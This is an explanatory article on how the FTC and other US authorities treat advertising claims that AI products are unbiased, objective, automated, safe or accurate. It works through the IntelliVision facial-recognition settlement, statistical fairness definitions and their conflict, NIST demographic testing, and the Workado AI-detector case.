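# Enforcement against marketing claims that AI systems are neutral, objective or free of bias

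## When is a claim about an AI system legally deceptive?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) often advertise it as unbiased, objective, fully automated or safe. In the United States, such advertising falls mainly under general consumer protection law. The central provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces and which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Regulators long applied these rules to products such as mouthwash, diet pills and used cars, and now also apply them to software.

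Four invented claims, close to ones in real marketing, help to show how the rules work:

- A vendor of hiring software promises "unbiased hiring decisions."
- A chatbot company promises "objective answers to any question."
- An accounting service promises "fully automated bookkeeping."
- A maker of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, calls its agent "safe to run on your company's systems."

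None of these claims is obviously a lie. Whether any of them is unlawful depends on what buyers take it to mean, whether that meaning matters to them, and what evidence the seller had when it published the ad.

### The three-part test

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to a congressional committee, now known as the Policy Statement on Deception. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer, the consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Two commissioners dissented, but the test has lasted. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026), a filing by a media advocacy group, cites a 2019 appeals court decision that uses the same three elements.

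The FTC need not show that an ad fooled any particular customer, as Jindia and colleagues note. The seller's motive is also irrelevant, which *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) calls well settled. So a vendor can break the law even if it sincerely believes that its hiring software is unbiased.

An omission can also be deceptive, but only if the seller's words or the sale itself gave buyers a false belief that the omission leaves uncorrected. Suppose a bookkeeping company has clerks type in half of its customers' receipts. It could probably advertise "bookkeeping" without mentioning the clerks, but advertising "fully automated" bookkeeping without mentioning them would mislead buyers.

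### What an advertisement claims

An express claim states its message directly. "Fully automated" comes close to an express claim that software does the work and people do not. An implied claim is a message that a reasonable reader takes from an ad that does not state it. To find implied claims, the FTC looks at the whole ad, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", in the words of a court that the FTC quotes. For example, the label of Listerine mouthwash said that it killed germs by the million, directly above a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two lines together implied that killing the germs would prevent or cure colds. Similarly, a bookkeeping firm that printed "fully automated" beside a picture of a locked filing cabinet might be making an implied claim about privacy.

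If an ad has several reasonable meanings, the seller is liable for any that are false, even when the main message is accurate. A false meaning counts even if most consumers do not take it from the ad, because the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". However, a seller is not liable for a misconception held by only a few people, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

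This rule makes "unbiased" a hard claim to substantiate because customers may interpret the word differently. One employer may take it to mean that the developers had no wish to discriminate, and another that the software makes mistakes equally often about men and women. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, applied the rule to IntelliVision, a facial recognition company that had advertised "zero gender or racial bias". He reasoned that because the company had not said which definition of bias it meant, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, expressly declined to pick a definition for the whole industry. A vendor can limit what it has to prove by choosing a definition and stating it in the advertisement. If it says "In our last audit, men and women with the same qualifications received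 the same average score", it has to prove only that.

"Objective" is harder, because it is less clear what readers take the word to mean. The FTC can identify an implied claim by reading the ad if the meaning is evident. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as surveys, testimony from experts or customers, or copy tests, in which researchers show people an ad and ask what it means. In a 1976 case about unmarked souvenirs in Alaskan shops, the FTC dismissed its own staff's complaint because the staff had offered no adequate evidence for their argument that shoppers would assume Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand.

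In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC assumes that consumers reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy from AI systems (FTC 2026). Sayyed objects that the agency derives one industry-wide promise from different companies' slogans, without evidence of how readers interpret any of them. The objection has force for a slogan such as "Meet your thinking partner", but much less for the sample chatbot company, which used the word "objective" itself.

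Under the 1983 statement, accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, since many readers see only the headline. Fine print may not correct it either. If an agent maker's home page says its product is "safe to run on your company's systems" and its terms of service warn about lost files, the warning probably does not correct the claim.

### Buyers who are businesses

AI companies sell much of their software to other businesses, which are also protected from deceptive claims. In guidance from April 2021, Elisa Jillson of the FTC wrote that statements "to business customers and consumers alike" must be truthful and backed by evidence. Her example was a developer that promises employers "100% unbiased hiring decisions" after building its algorithm on data that lacked racial or gender diversity. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes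 a recent case in which the FTC accused Air AI of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about earnings, refunds and the performance of what it sold. The proposed order carries an $18 million judgment.

The FTC judges an ad aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, so the same claim can mean different things depending on the buyer. It reads a drug ad for doctors, for example, in light of what doctors know. A bank with its own statisticians might know that "unbiased" has several technical meanings and ask which one the vendor meant, while the owner of two restaurants would not. A buyer's expertise does not necessarily help the seller, because a specialist could also take the word to refer to a recognized test and so expect more proof than a layperson would.

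### Fact and puffery

Puffery is praise too vague or subjective to test, and the FTC generally leaves it alone because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. But context can make such praise deceptive. When a seller of television antennas defended the phrase "electronic miracle" as puffery, the FTC rejected the defense because the phrase, used alongside other gross exaggerations, lent weight to the suggestion that the antenna was better than others.

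Opinions get similar latitude, with exceptions. The FTC can act on an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misstates the basis for it, or if the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. It generally treats the opinions of experts as fact. An AI developer usually knows far more about its system than anyone else does, so a laboratory that says "we believe our agent is safe" has less protection than a restaurant that says "we believe you'll love it."

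Sayyed classifies the real slogans "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery, but treats a claim that an AI replaces a lawyer or detects weapons as one that evidence can refute. By the same standard, "fully automated bookkeeping" is a factual claim. So is "unbiased hiring decisions", even though there are several ways to measure bias, and adding "100%" makes it more clearly factual.

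A claim that a chatbot gives "objective answers to any question" is testable when the question is about the boiling point of water. When the user wants advice about a marriage, Sayyed argues, the best output "is not an objective fact the Commission can find". That seems right about the quality of the advice. But "objective" may also describe how the company built the chatbot, for instance that nobody tuned it to favor a viewpoint, and that is true or false whatever the question.

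The meaning of "safe" depends most on context. In "safe, friendly AI for everyone", it may convey little more than a general feeling. "Safe to run on your company's systems" concerns specific risks, such as deleted files and leaked passwords, and a reasonable buyer would take it seriously. The FTC has also long been stricter about safety claims. In a 1972 decision on Firestone's tire advertising, it wrote that it required "scrupulous accuracy" in them.

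### Materiality

A false claim violates Section 5 only if it is material, meaning that it matters to buyers, but the FTC seldom has trouble showing this. It presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a company would not pay to advertise something its customers ignored. It also treats claims that significantly concern health or safety as material, and often presumes that claims about a product's purpose, cost or effectiveness are too. The presumption may not apply to other implied claims, and the FTC has committed itself to "special caution" with them. It may then need a survey, credible testimony, or proof that products with the advertised feature sell for more.

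The FTC takes customers' preferences as given, whether or not those preferences are wise. The bookkeeping firm might show that its clerks are more accurate than any software, but its claim is still material if customers chose the firm because they did not want strangers reading their receipts, or simply because they liked the idea of automation.

One passage of the 1983 statement favors AI companies. Under it, the FTC looks closely before suing over a product that is cheap, bought often and easy for customers to judge, because a seller who needs repeat customers has little to gain from lying. Sayyed thinks that many general-purpose AI services fit this description, while granting that some outputs are harder to judge than others. The argument looks weak for the sample claims. An employer who sees one applicant's score at a time cannot see a pattern across ten thousand applicants, and a bookkeeping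 customer sees the finished accounts but not the clerks who worked on them.

### Why an unproven claim can be unlawful

Instead of proving that a claim is false, the FTC can show that the seller lacked substantiation, the evidence a seller must have before making a factual claim. The doctrine goes back to a 1972 decision about Pfizer's advertising of a sunburn remedy. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article on the decision, recounts the FTC's warning that a claim without a reasonable basis would violate Section 5 whether or not it was true.

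The FTC (1984) explained in its policy statement on substantiation that an objective claim about a product implies that the seller has good grounds for making it. Buyers would rely less on the ad if they knew the seller had no such grounds. Without them, the implied claim is false, even if the product claim happens to be true.

A company therefore needs evidence before it makes the claim. If the hiring vendor starts advertising its product as "unbiased" in January and commissions its first audit in June, it is in violation from January on, even if the audit finds no disparity. The FTC might well drop the matter, since it allows itself to consider later evidence when deciding whether to sue and how broad an order to seek. But it will not hold off while a company gathers its first evidence.

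How much proof is enough? If an ad mentions its proof ("tests show"), the seller needs at least that proof. If it does not, the seller needs a "reasonable basis", which the FTC determines from a list known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the proof
- the amount of proof that experts in the field consider reasonable

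These factors are easy to apply to the bookkeeping firm, which only has to look at its own operations, at almost no cost. For the agent maker, the factors conflict. A false claim of safety could lead to a customer losing its data, which is a reason to require a lot of proof, but thorough testing is expensive and experts disagree about how much is enough.

The leading modern case on how much proof advertisers need is *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, which concerned pomegranate juice. POM had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies, and its ads linked the juice to the treatment or prevention of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Judge Srinivasan (2015), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the findings. In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice and nine did not, and a measure of plaque fell by up to 30% among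 the drinkers. POM kept advertising the 30% figure after two larger randomized studies, of 73 and 289 people, found no significant difference. In the erectile dysfunction study, POM publicized the result of an unvalidated one-question test, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and left out the validated questionnaire, which had shown no benefit.

The court upheld the FTC's finding of deception. It held that the ads were deceptive despite words such as "preliminary" and "promising", because they made the results sound so positive. The court also agreed that POM needed at least one randomized, controlled trial on humans before claiming that its products treat or prevent a disease, since experts in the relevant fields require one to establish cause and effect. But it struck down the FTC's demand for two such trials before any disease claim, because the FTC had not adequately justified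 it.

Srinivasan also explained a distinction that carries over to AI. An efficacy claim suggests only that a product works, and the Pfizer factors govern it. An establishment claim suggests that science has shown that the product works. If it names a particular kind of proof, the seller must have that kind. If it is general, as in "medically proven", the seller needs evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientific community. "Unbiased hiring decisions" is an efficacy claim, while "scientifically proven to be unbiased" is an establishment claim and much riskier, because people who study bias in software do not agree on a single test for it. Expert witnesses could state the medical standard for the FTC, but in an AI case the two sides may first have to argue about what the standard is. Whatever the standard, though, a vendor that publishes its one good test result and leaves out the bad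 ones is in much the same position as POM.

### Who can sue, and for whom

The FTC acts on behalf of consumers and can order a company to stop, but its power to collect money is limited. DiResta describes the agency's "dual approach" to AI: it still pursues false statements about AI products but has dropped theories that treat the tools themselves as the problem. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. The original complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone.

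State attorneys general enforce state laws against deceptive practices, which are often worded more broadly. In April 2024 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office issued an *Attorney General Advisory* on how the state's existing laws apply to AI. It lists claims that the office considers unfair or deceptive, including calling a system fully automated when people do part of the work, and untested claims that a system is free from bias or not susceptible to malicious use. Three of the four sample claims are close to claims on this list.

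The Securities and Exchange Commission protects investors, so it considers whether a false statement would matter to someone deciding where to invest. Its cases have helped to popularize the term "AI washing", which means overstating how far a product uses AI or what its AI can do. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over such statements. If the bookkeeping firm falsely told investors that software did all the work, it could face the same charge even if it had misled no customers.

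Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, if a rival's ad has harmed their sales or reputation. Consumers cannot sue under that statute or Section 5, which only the FTC enforces. They rely on state consumer protection laws, some of which, including the one in Massachusetts, also let business customers sue.

These private plaintiffs usually have a heavier burden of proof than the FTC. Courts generally require them to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just that the seller has no evidence for it. A rival challenging a claim of "unbiased hiring decisions" would need its own test results, from software it may have no right to examine. European countries have their own bans on misleading commercial practices.

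### Deception and discrimination

A deception case about bias depends on whether the seller's claims match what it sold or could prove, while a discrimination case depends on how people fare. Jindia and colleagues describe two main forms of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, in which a practice has discriminatory effects regardless of intent.

Deception and discrimination are separate violations, and either can occur without the other. A vendor that has never mentioned bias has made no false promise of neutrality, but its software could still be unlawfully discriminatory if it rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. Another vendor's software may treat every group alike, but the vendor still broke Section 5 if it advertised the software as "unbiased" without having checked. The deception injures the employer, who relied on the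 ad when buying the software. A rejected applicant probably never saw the ad, and gains little if the vendor responds by removing the word "unbiased" from its website.

Some states link discrimination by AI systems to deception. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says that such discrimination falls under a separate statute, which covers developers, suppliers and businesses that use the systems, and that violating this statute may also be an unfair or deceptive practice.

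## What does a seller promise by saying an AI system has no bias?

IntelliVision Technologies sells facial recognition software to manufacturers and other large buyers. Its parent company sold a home security system and a smart home touch panel that used the software to let customers gain access by scanning their faces. From late 2018 until early 2024, IntelliVision's website advertised the software as free of racial and gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC charged IntelliVision with deception, though neither the company nor the FTC said what it meant by "bias".

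### The case against IntelliVision

The FTC's *Complaint* contains three versions of the promise from IntelliVision's website: that the software could "detect faces of all ethnicities, without racial bias", that it had "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces", and that the company had developed its models with diverse data "to ensure no built-in bias". IntelliVision also promised on the website that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video of someone else's face (spoofing). In presentations to trade customers, it claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

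Count I of the complaint dealt with accuracy and training. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not millions, and had then used technology to create variants of those images. Variants may help a model handle odd angles and poor lighting, but they add no new people to the training data. IntelliVision had also submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. As of December 2023, none ranked among the 100 best for false negatives, which are failures to recognize that two photos show the same person.

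In Count II, which dealt with bias, the FTC alleged that NIST's public results showed that the error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms differed by sex and region of birth, and that the company had no tests that supported its claims. Count III similarly alleged that IntelliVision's tests of its protection against spoofing were too weak to support such an absolute promise, and that the company had not checked whether the protection worked equally well for different demographic groups.

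The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's claims about accuracy and training were false or misleading, but that its claims about bias and spoofing were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It could therefore win on Count II, which concerns bias, by showing that IntelliVision lacked proof, without first settling what freedom from bias means.

All five commissioners voted to issue the complaint and accept a settlement. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no judge ruled on the FTC's reasoning. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from misrepresenting the accuracy of its facial recognition technology, its ability to detect spoofing, or how it performs on people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company also may not make any claim about effectiveness, accuracy or "lack of bias" unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support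 the claim. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate that testing objectively, using methods that experts in the field generally accept.

The company must also document its tests, including the method, the source and number of images, the number of different people in them, any techniques that altered the images, and any demographic information it collected. (Counting people separately from images would have exposed the claim about millions of faces.) It must record results that contradict its claims as well as those that support them.

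The order lasts 20 years and requires no payment. When the FTC announced the settlement, it said each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744. The proposed order received no public comments, and the FTC made it final by another 5–0 vote.

The order does not define "lack of bias" and leaves the matter to expert testing. That works if the phrase refers to error rates, but less well if it refers to the developers' motives, which no test on photographs can measure.

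### Why the FTC left the word undefined

Ferguson supported Counts I and III "without reservation" and wrote separately to explain his vote on Count II. He worried that people would take Count II as an official definition that software is unbiased only if it makes each kind of error equally often for every race and sex. He did not accept that definition as the only one or necessarily the best, and called the question "open to philosophical and political dispute".

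He listed other things that bias might depend on:

- whether the developers intended to discriminate
- how hard they tried to avoid artificial disparities when they trained the system
- whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world that the system is supposed to describe
- whether a disparity comes from gaps in knowledge that nobody could close, or could close only at too high a cost

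Ferguson still voted for the count, applying the rule that a seller who leaves a word undefined must support every reasonable reading of it. One reasonable reading of "no bias" was equal error rates, which IntelliVision did not have.

This reasoning takes away what many developers would see as their best defense. A company with good motives and carefully chosen training data may be unbiased in two of the senses on Ferguson's list and still lose because its software makes more mistakes about women than about men. Ferguson wrote only for himself, though, and the rule does not cover every conceivable meaning of bias.

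The rule is strict but workable for face matching, because a seller can measure its error rates and either fix the gaps or stop making the claim. It is harder to follow for software that predicts what people will do, because some reasonable meanings of "no bias" contradict each other.

### Three statistical definitions

If a tool flags defendants it predicts will commit another crime within two years, a court might ask whether it treats two groups of defendants equally. A statistician could answer that question in at least three ways.

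- Equal error rates: the tool has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups. Among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly flags the same share of each group. Among people who will, it misses the same share.
- Equal predictive value: a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who do go on to reoffend.
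- Equal selection rates: the tool flags the same share of each group, whatever those people later do.

Different people care about different definitions. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the false positive rate, which is the chance that the tool will wrongly flag someone like them. A judge who sees a flag cares about predictive value. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains that an auditor can check for equal selection rates without knowing how anyone's case turned out, whereas error rates require reliable information about the true outcomes. Many legal and professional frameworks use selection rates for this reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

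### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova set out the relationship between these quantities in one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.

The equation follows from counting people. Out of every 100 defendants in a group, 100 × p will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying these three quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the 100 × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

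Suppose two groups have 1,000 defendants each. Half of group A will reoffend, but only a fifth of group B will. The tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
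| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups (equal PPV), and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each (equal FNR). Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the groups have different reoffending rates (p) but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, so better programming cannot remove the gap without changing at least one of those numbers. The only useful exception is a PPV of 100%, when the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

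A vendor could equalize the error rates instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions setting a separate threshold for each group as one method. But if the tool wrongly flagged 20% of the people in group B who will not reoffend, to match group A, it would wrongly flag 160 people. That is as many as it flags correctly, so a flag in group B would be right only half the time. Some buyers would also call it bias to judge two people with the same score differently because of their group.

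If being unbiased means having equal selection rates across groups, a tool that never made a mistake would be biased. It would flag every future reoffender and nobody else, which means flagging 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

The conflict extends beyond this example. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) considers versions of the three definitions that apply to the whole range of risk scores, not just one cut-off. It proves that if base rates differ, no score can satisfy any two of the definitions unless it is perfect or has no predictive value. Even such scores cannot satisfy both equal selection rates and equal predictive value.

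The best-known real dispute concerned COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. Of these defendants, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates. Some critics thought that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but the imbalance remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

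Suppose a vendor advertises such a tool as having "zero racial bias" and does not explain the phrase. Some court officials could reasonably take it to mean equal error rates across racial groups, and others that a high score is equally reliable for each group. Under Ferguson's approach, the vendor would have to substantiate both readings. It cannot do so if base rates differ between the groups, unless its tool never flags anyone wrongly. The FTC would still have to show that buyers do read the claim in both ways. If they do, more testing would not help the vendor substantiate the advertisement.

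Some risk scores can still be more unfair than others. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) measured how large the conflict is. They considered scores that are right on average across the whole population, so that of all the people with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% do reoffend. Even then, the same score may correspond to different actual risks in different groups, or people with the same outcome may get different average scores depending on their group. They showed that the weighted net total of these inequalities equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positive outcomes and its share of the negative ones.

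In the example above, group A accounts for 71% of the reoffenders and 38% of everyone else, so the total would be about a third of the mean squared error. A vendor that makes its score more accurate reduces the total. A vendor that adjusts the score without making it more accurate just exchanges one kind of unfairness for another, which is largely what Elzayn and Goldin found when they tried existing fairness methods on standard datasets. (It is a net total, so inequalities in opposite directions can cancel out. A small total is therefore not proof that a score is fair.)

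### Why face matching is different

The same equation applies to facial recognition but has much less effect there. In face matching, a "positive" is a pair of photos the software declares to be the same person, and the base rate is the share of comparisons in which both photos really are of the same person. That share is high at the entrance to a building, where nearly everyone is who they claim to be.

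Suppose that 99% of the people from one group who come to the entrance are genuine, compared with 90% from another, and that the software has a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 and a false negative rate of 1% for both groups. Its positive predictive value would then be above 99.999% for each group. The two values differ slightly, so the mathematical conflict remains, but errors are so rare that there is almost no unfairness and no customer would notice the difference.

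In face matching, the correct answer also already exists when the software compares two photos, whereas a defendant's future conduct may depend on events that have not happened yet. It is mathematically possible to make face matching equally accurate for everyone.

Some developers of face recognition software seem to have come close to eliminating bias. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST report, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos and found differences between demographic groups in most of the algorithms. False positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates usually by a factor of less than 3. But some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference in false positives. On high-quality photos, false positive rates were generally highest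 for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, but several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that much of the gap depends on how developers build and train their software, not only on the faces themselves.

If IntelliVision was promising equal error rates, its claim might have been true of a better product, at least approximately. That makes this a fairly ordinary case of an advertisement that did not match the product.

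### What NIST finds now

NIST has continued its tests, and it avoids the word "bias". Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that NIST prefers "demographic differential" because "bias" has different meanings in statistics, sociology, engineering and other fields.

Most of the differences result from the threshold. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches that threshold. A system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photo. If the software tends to give higher scores to pairs of different women than to pairs of different men, the same threshold will produce more false matches among women.

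Rates of false matches can still differ greatly between demographic groups. Grother (2026), in the June presentation *Face Recognition*, described a 2023 algorithm that wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men between 20 and 35. Most of the algorithms in NIST's continuing tests of one-to-one matching, which compares two photos, show some demographic difference in false matches.

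The differences matter more when software compares a face with a whole database, since every entry is another chance for a false match. Grother gave a simplified example with a database of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs in the smaller group and 1 in 10 million in the larger one. Running 1,000 searches per group for people who aren't in the database would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

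NIST's own database searches show how hard it is to sum up such results in one figure. In one example, NIST reported a false positive rate for East Asian women about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. But the database contained about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, and NIST warns that the results do not carry over to other databases. If false matches come mainly from within a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the imbalance would explain a factor of about 3.4, leaving a roughly sixtyfold difference due to the algorithm.

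Some of the causes lie outside the software. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page with results from one-to-one tests, false negatives depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting can leave dark-skinned faces underexposed, and a camera not adjusted for height may capture very tall or short people at a bad angle. False positives occur even in excellent photos. They arise mainly because some faces resemble each other, and can be worse if the training data included too few people from a group.

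A related technology, software that estimates a person's age from a photo, has shown signs of progress. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade press report on NIST's results, described falling error rates and smaller demographic gaps among the newest algorithms at the time.

The think tank ITIF concluded from the 2019 data, in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), that the best facial recognition algorithms were not biased. Its main evidence is that five of the 17 most accurate algorithms had false negative rates below 1% in every demographic group. That is a good result, but the larger gaps between groups were in false positives. ITIF's stronger argument is that an algorithm can have different error rates for different groups and still be highly accurate. A family with a face scanner on its front door may not care whether the false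 positive rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. But a seller who promises "zero" bias has promised that there is no difference between groups, and a hundredfold difference breaks that promise even if both rates are tiny.

### No learning system is free of assumptions

In computer science, "bias" has another meaning, and in that sense every system that learns from data must be biased. The argument for this is based on the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s.

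Suppose a hiring program uses three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a degree, so there are eight possible types of applicant. The employer has records of how six of these types performed in the job, and the program has to predict how the other two would perform. Each of those two types might perform well or badly, which makes four possibilities. If all four are equally likely, any prediction method, however sophisticated, will be right about one of the two types on average, the same as a coin toss.

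According to the theorems, no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen, when results are averaged over every conceivable pattern. A program can do better than chance only by assuming something about the world, for example that applicants with similar records will perform similarly. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias. Some assumptions work far better than others because the real world contains regular patterns, but a program with no assumptions could not learn from its data.

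The theorems do not make every claim of "no bias" deceptive. Few people who buy a home security system have inductive bias in mind, so the FTC would probably not treat it as a reasonable interpretation of the claim. Nor do the theorems imply that a system must be unfair to any particular group. They do rule out the popular argument that software is neutral because it simply follows the data. Somebody has to decide how it should generalize from the data, and developers and customers make several other decisions that can affect groups differently.

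One choice is which data to use. Even a very large set of photos may contain few older women from West Africa, and creating variants of the existing faces does not fix that.

Developers also have to choose what to treat as the correct answer, which they call the label. A tool that predicts crime usually learns from records of arrests or convictions, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that arrest data can show a gap between communities that the police watch closely and those they do not. If so, part of the difference in base rates may come from policing and not from behavior. A vendor could achieve equal error rates when measured against those records and still repeat any distortions in them. Face matching has a smaller version of this problem. Grother notes that some apparent errors in large databases occur because the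 same person is on file under two identities.

The threshold is a further decision that the vendor often does not make. Grother describes it as a policy choice for the system's owner. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed matches, and the right balance depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that false negatives may matter most in medical screening, while false positives matter most when the result could put someone in jail. A vendor that promises "zero bias" is therefore making a promise about results that depend partly on a setting its customers control.

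### A narrower claim that could be true

Matsui Smola and Smola proved that a vendor cannot, at least in the strictest sense, support a broad claim that its system is unbiased by passing many fairness tests. If the data for two groups differ at all, even if the groups have the same base rate, a system can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some other test. In practice, the remaining differences may be too small to matter. In their experiment with COMPAS data, the unfairness that remained after the two best-chosen tests was too small to measure. They advise choosing criteria deliberately for the people whom the system will affect.

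The same advice works for advertising. A seller can name the criterion, report the result and describe the conditions of the test. A facial recognition company might write:

> In March 2026, an independent laboratory tested version 5 of our software at its standard threshold, using passport-style photos of adults. We compared results for eight groups: women and men from four regions of birth. In every group, the software wrongly matched fewer than 1 in 20,000 pairs of photos of different people. The highest rate was three times the lowest. Your results will depend on your cameras, lighting and threshold.

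This example is invented, but a good product could meet it. The company can prove each sentence if the laboratory tested enough people in each group to measure such rare errors. The statement also includes a threefold difference, so nobody could reasonably understand it as a promise of perfect equality. It is less catchy than "zero gender or racial bias", and the marketing department may prefer to say nothing about bias, which the law also allows.

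A company that sells risk scores needs to be more careful, since it can always find a definition of fairness that makes its product look good. The vendor of the tool in the table could truthfully say that, in both groups, 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. If it presented that figure as proof of fairness and left out the false positive rates of 20% and 5%, some buyers would be misled about how the tool treats people who would not reoffend. A better advertisement would give all of these numbers and explain that the vendor chose equally reliable flags over equal error rates. Buyers who disagree with that choice could then look for another product.

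Even a careful claim holds only for the version and settings that were tested. If the company retrains its model, or a customer lowers the threshold to reduce missed matches, the old test results no longer apply to the software in use.

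## What evidence does a claim about accuracy or error rates need?

Some AI companies advertise a specific figure, such as "98% accurate" or "fewer than 1 error in 100,000". Anyone with the right data can check such a claim, which makes it riskier for the seller than vague praise. In 2024 and 2025, American authorities challenged performance claims by the sellers of a detector of AI-written text, a program that summarizes hospital records, and a weapons scanner. All three companies settled without admitting that they had broken the law.

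### Workado relied on a test of the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. On its website, Workado claimed that the tool was 98% or 98.3% accurate for text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that the company had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. It marketed the tool mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

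According to the FTC's complaint, Workado did not build or train the model behind the tool. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They wanted to detect machine-written academic text, so they trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data contained no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and nothing from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

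The students tested their model properly, on texts they had kept out of the training data, and published the results. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from their test on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted other kinds of text. On those, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC's announcement of the case used "accuracy" more loosely than the complaint when it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text. In the complaint, accuracy means the share of all texts, human and AI, that the model classifies correctly. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% detection rate for AI-written text come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. The complaint's comparison of the tool to a coin toss is fair for AI-written text,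 but a coin would wrongly flag half of the human texts, while this model would flag about 4%.

Different customers care about different errors. A marketer who wants to know whether a text will pass as human needs a tool that catches AI writing, but an honest student needs one that doesn't flag human writing. With a false positive rate of even 4%, a tool would wrongly flag about four of every hundred essays that students wrote themselves.

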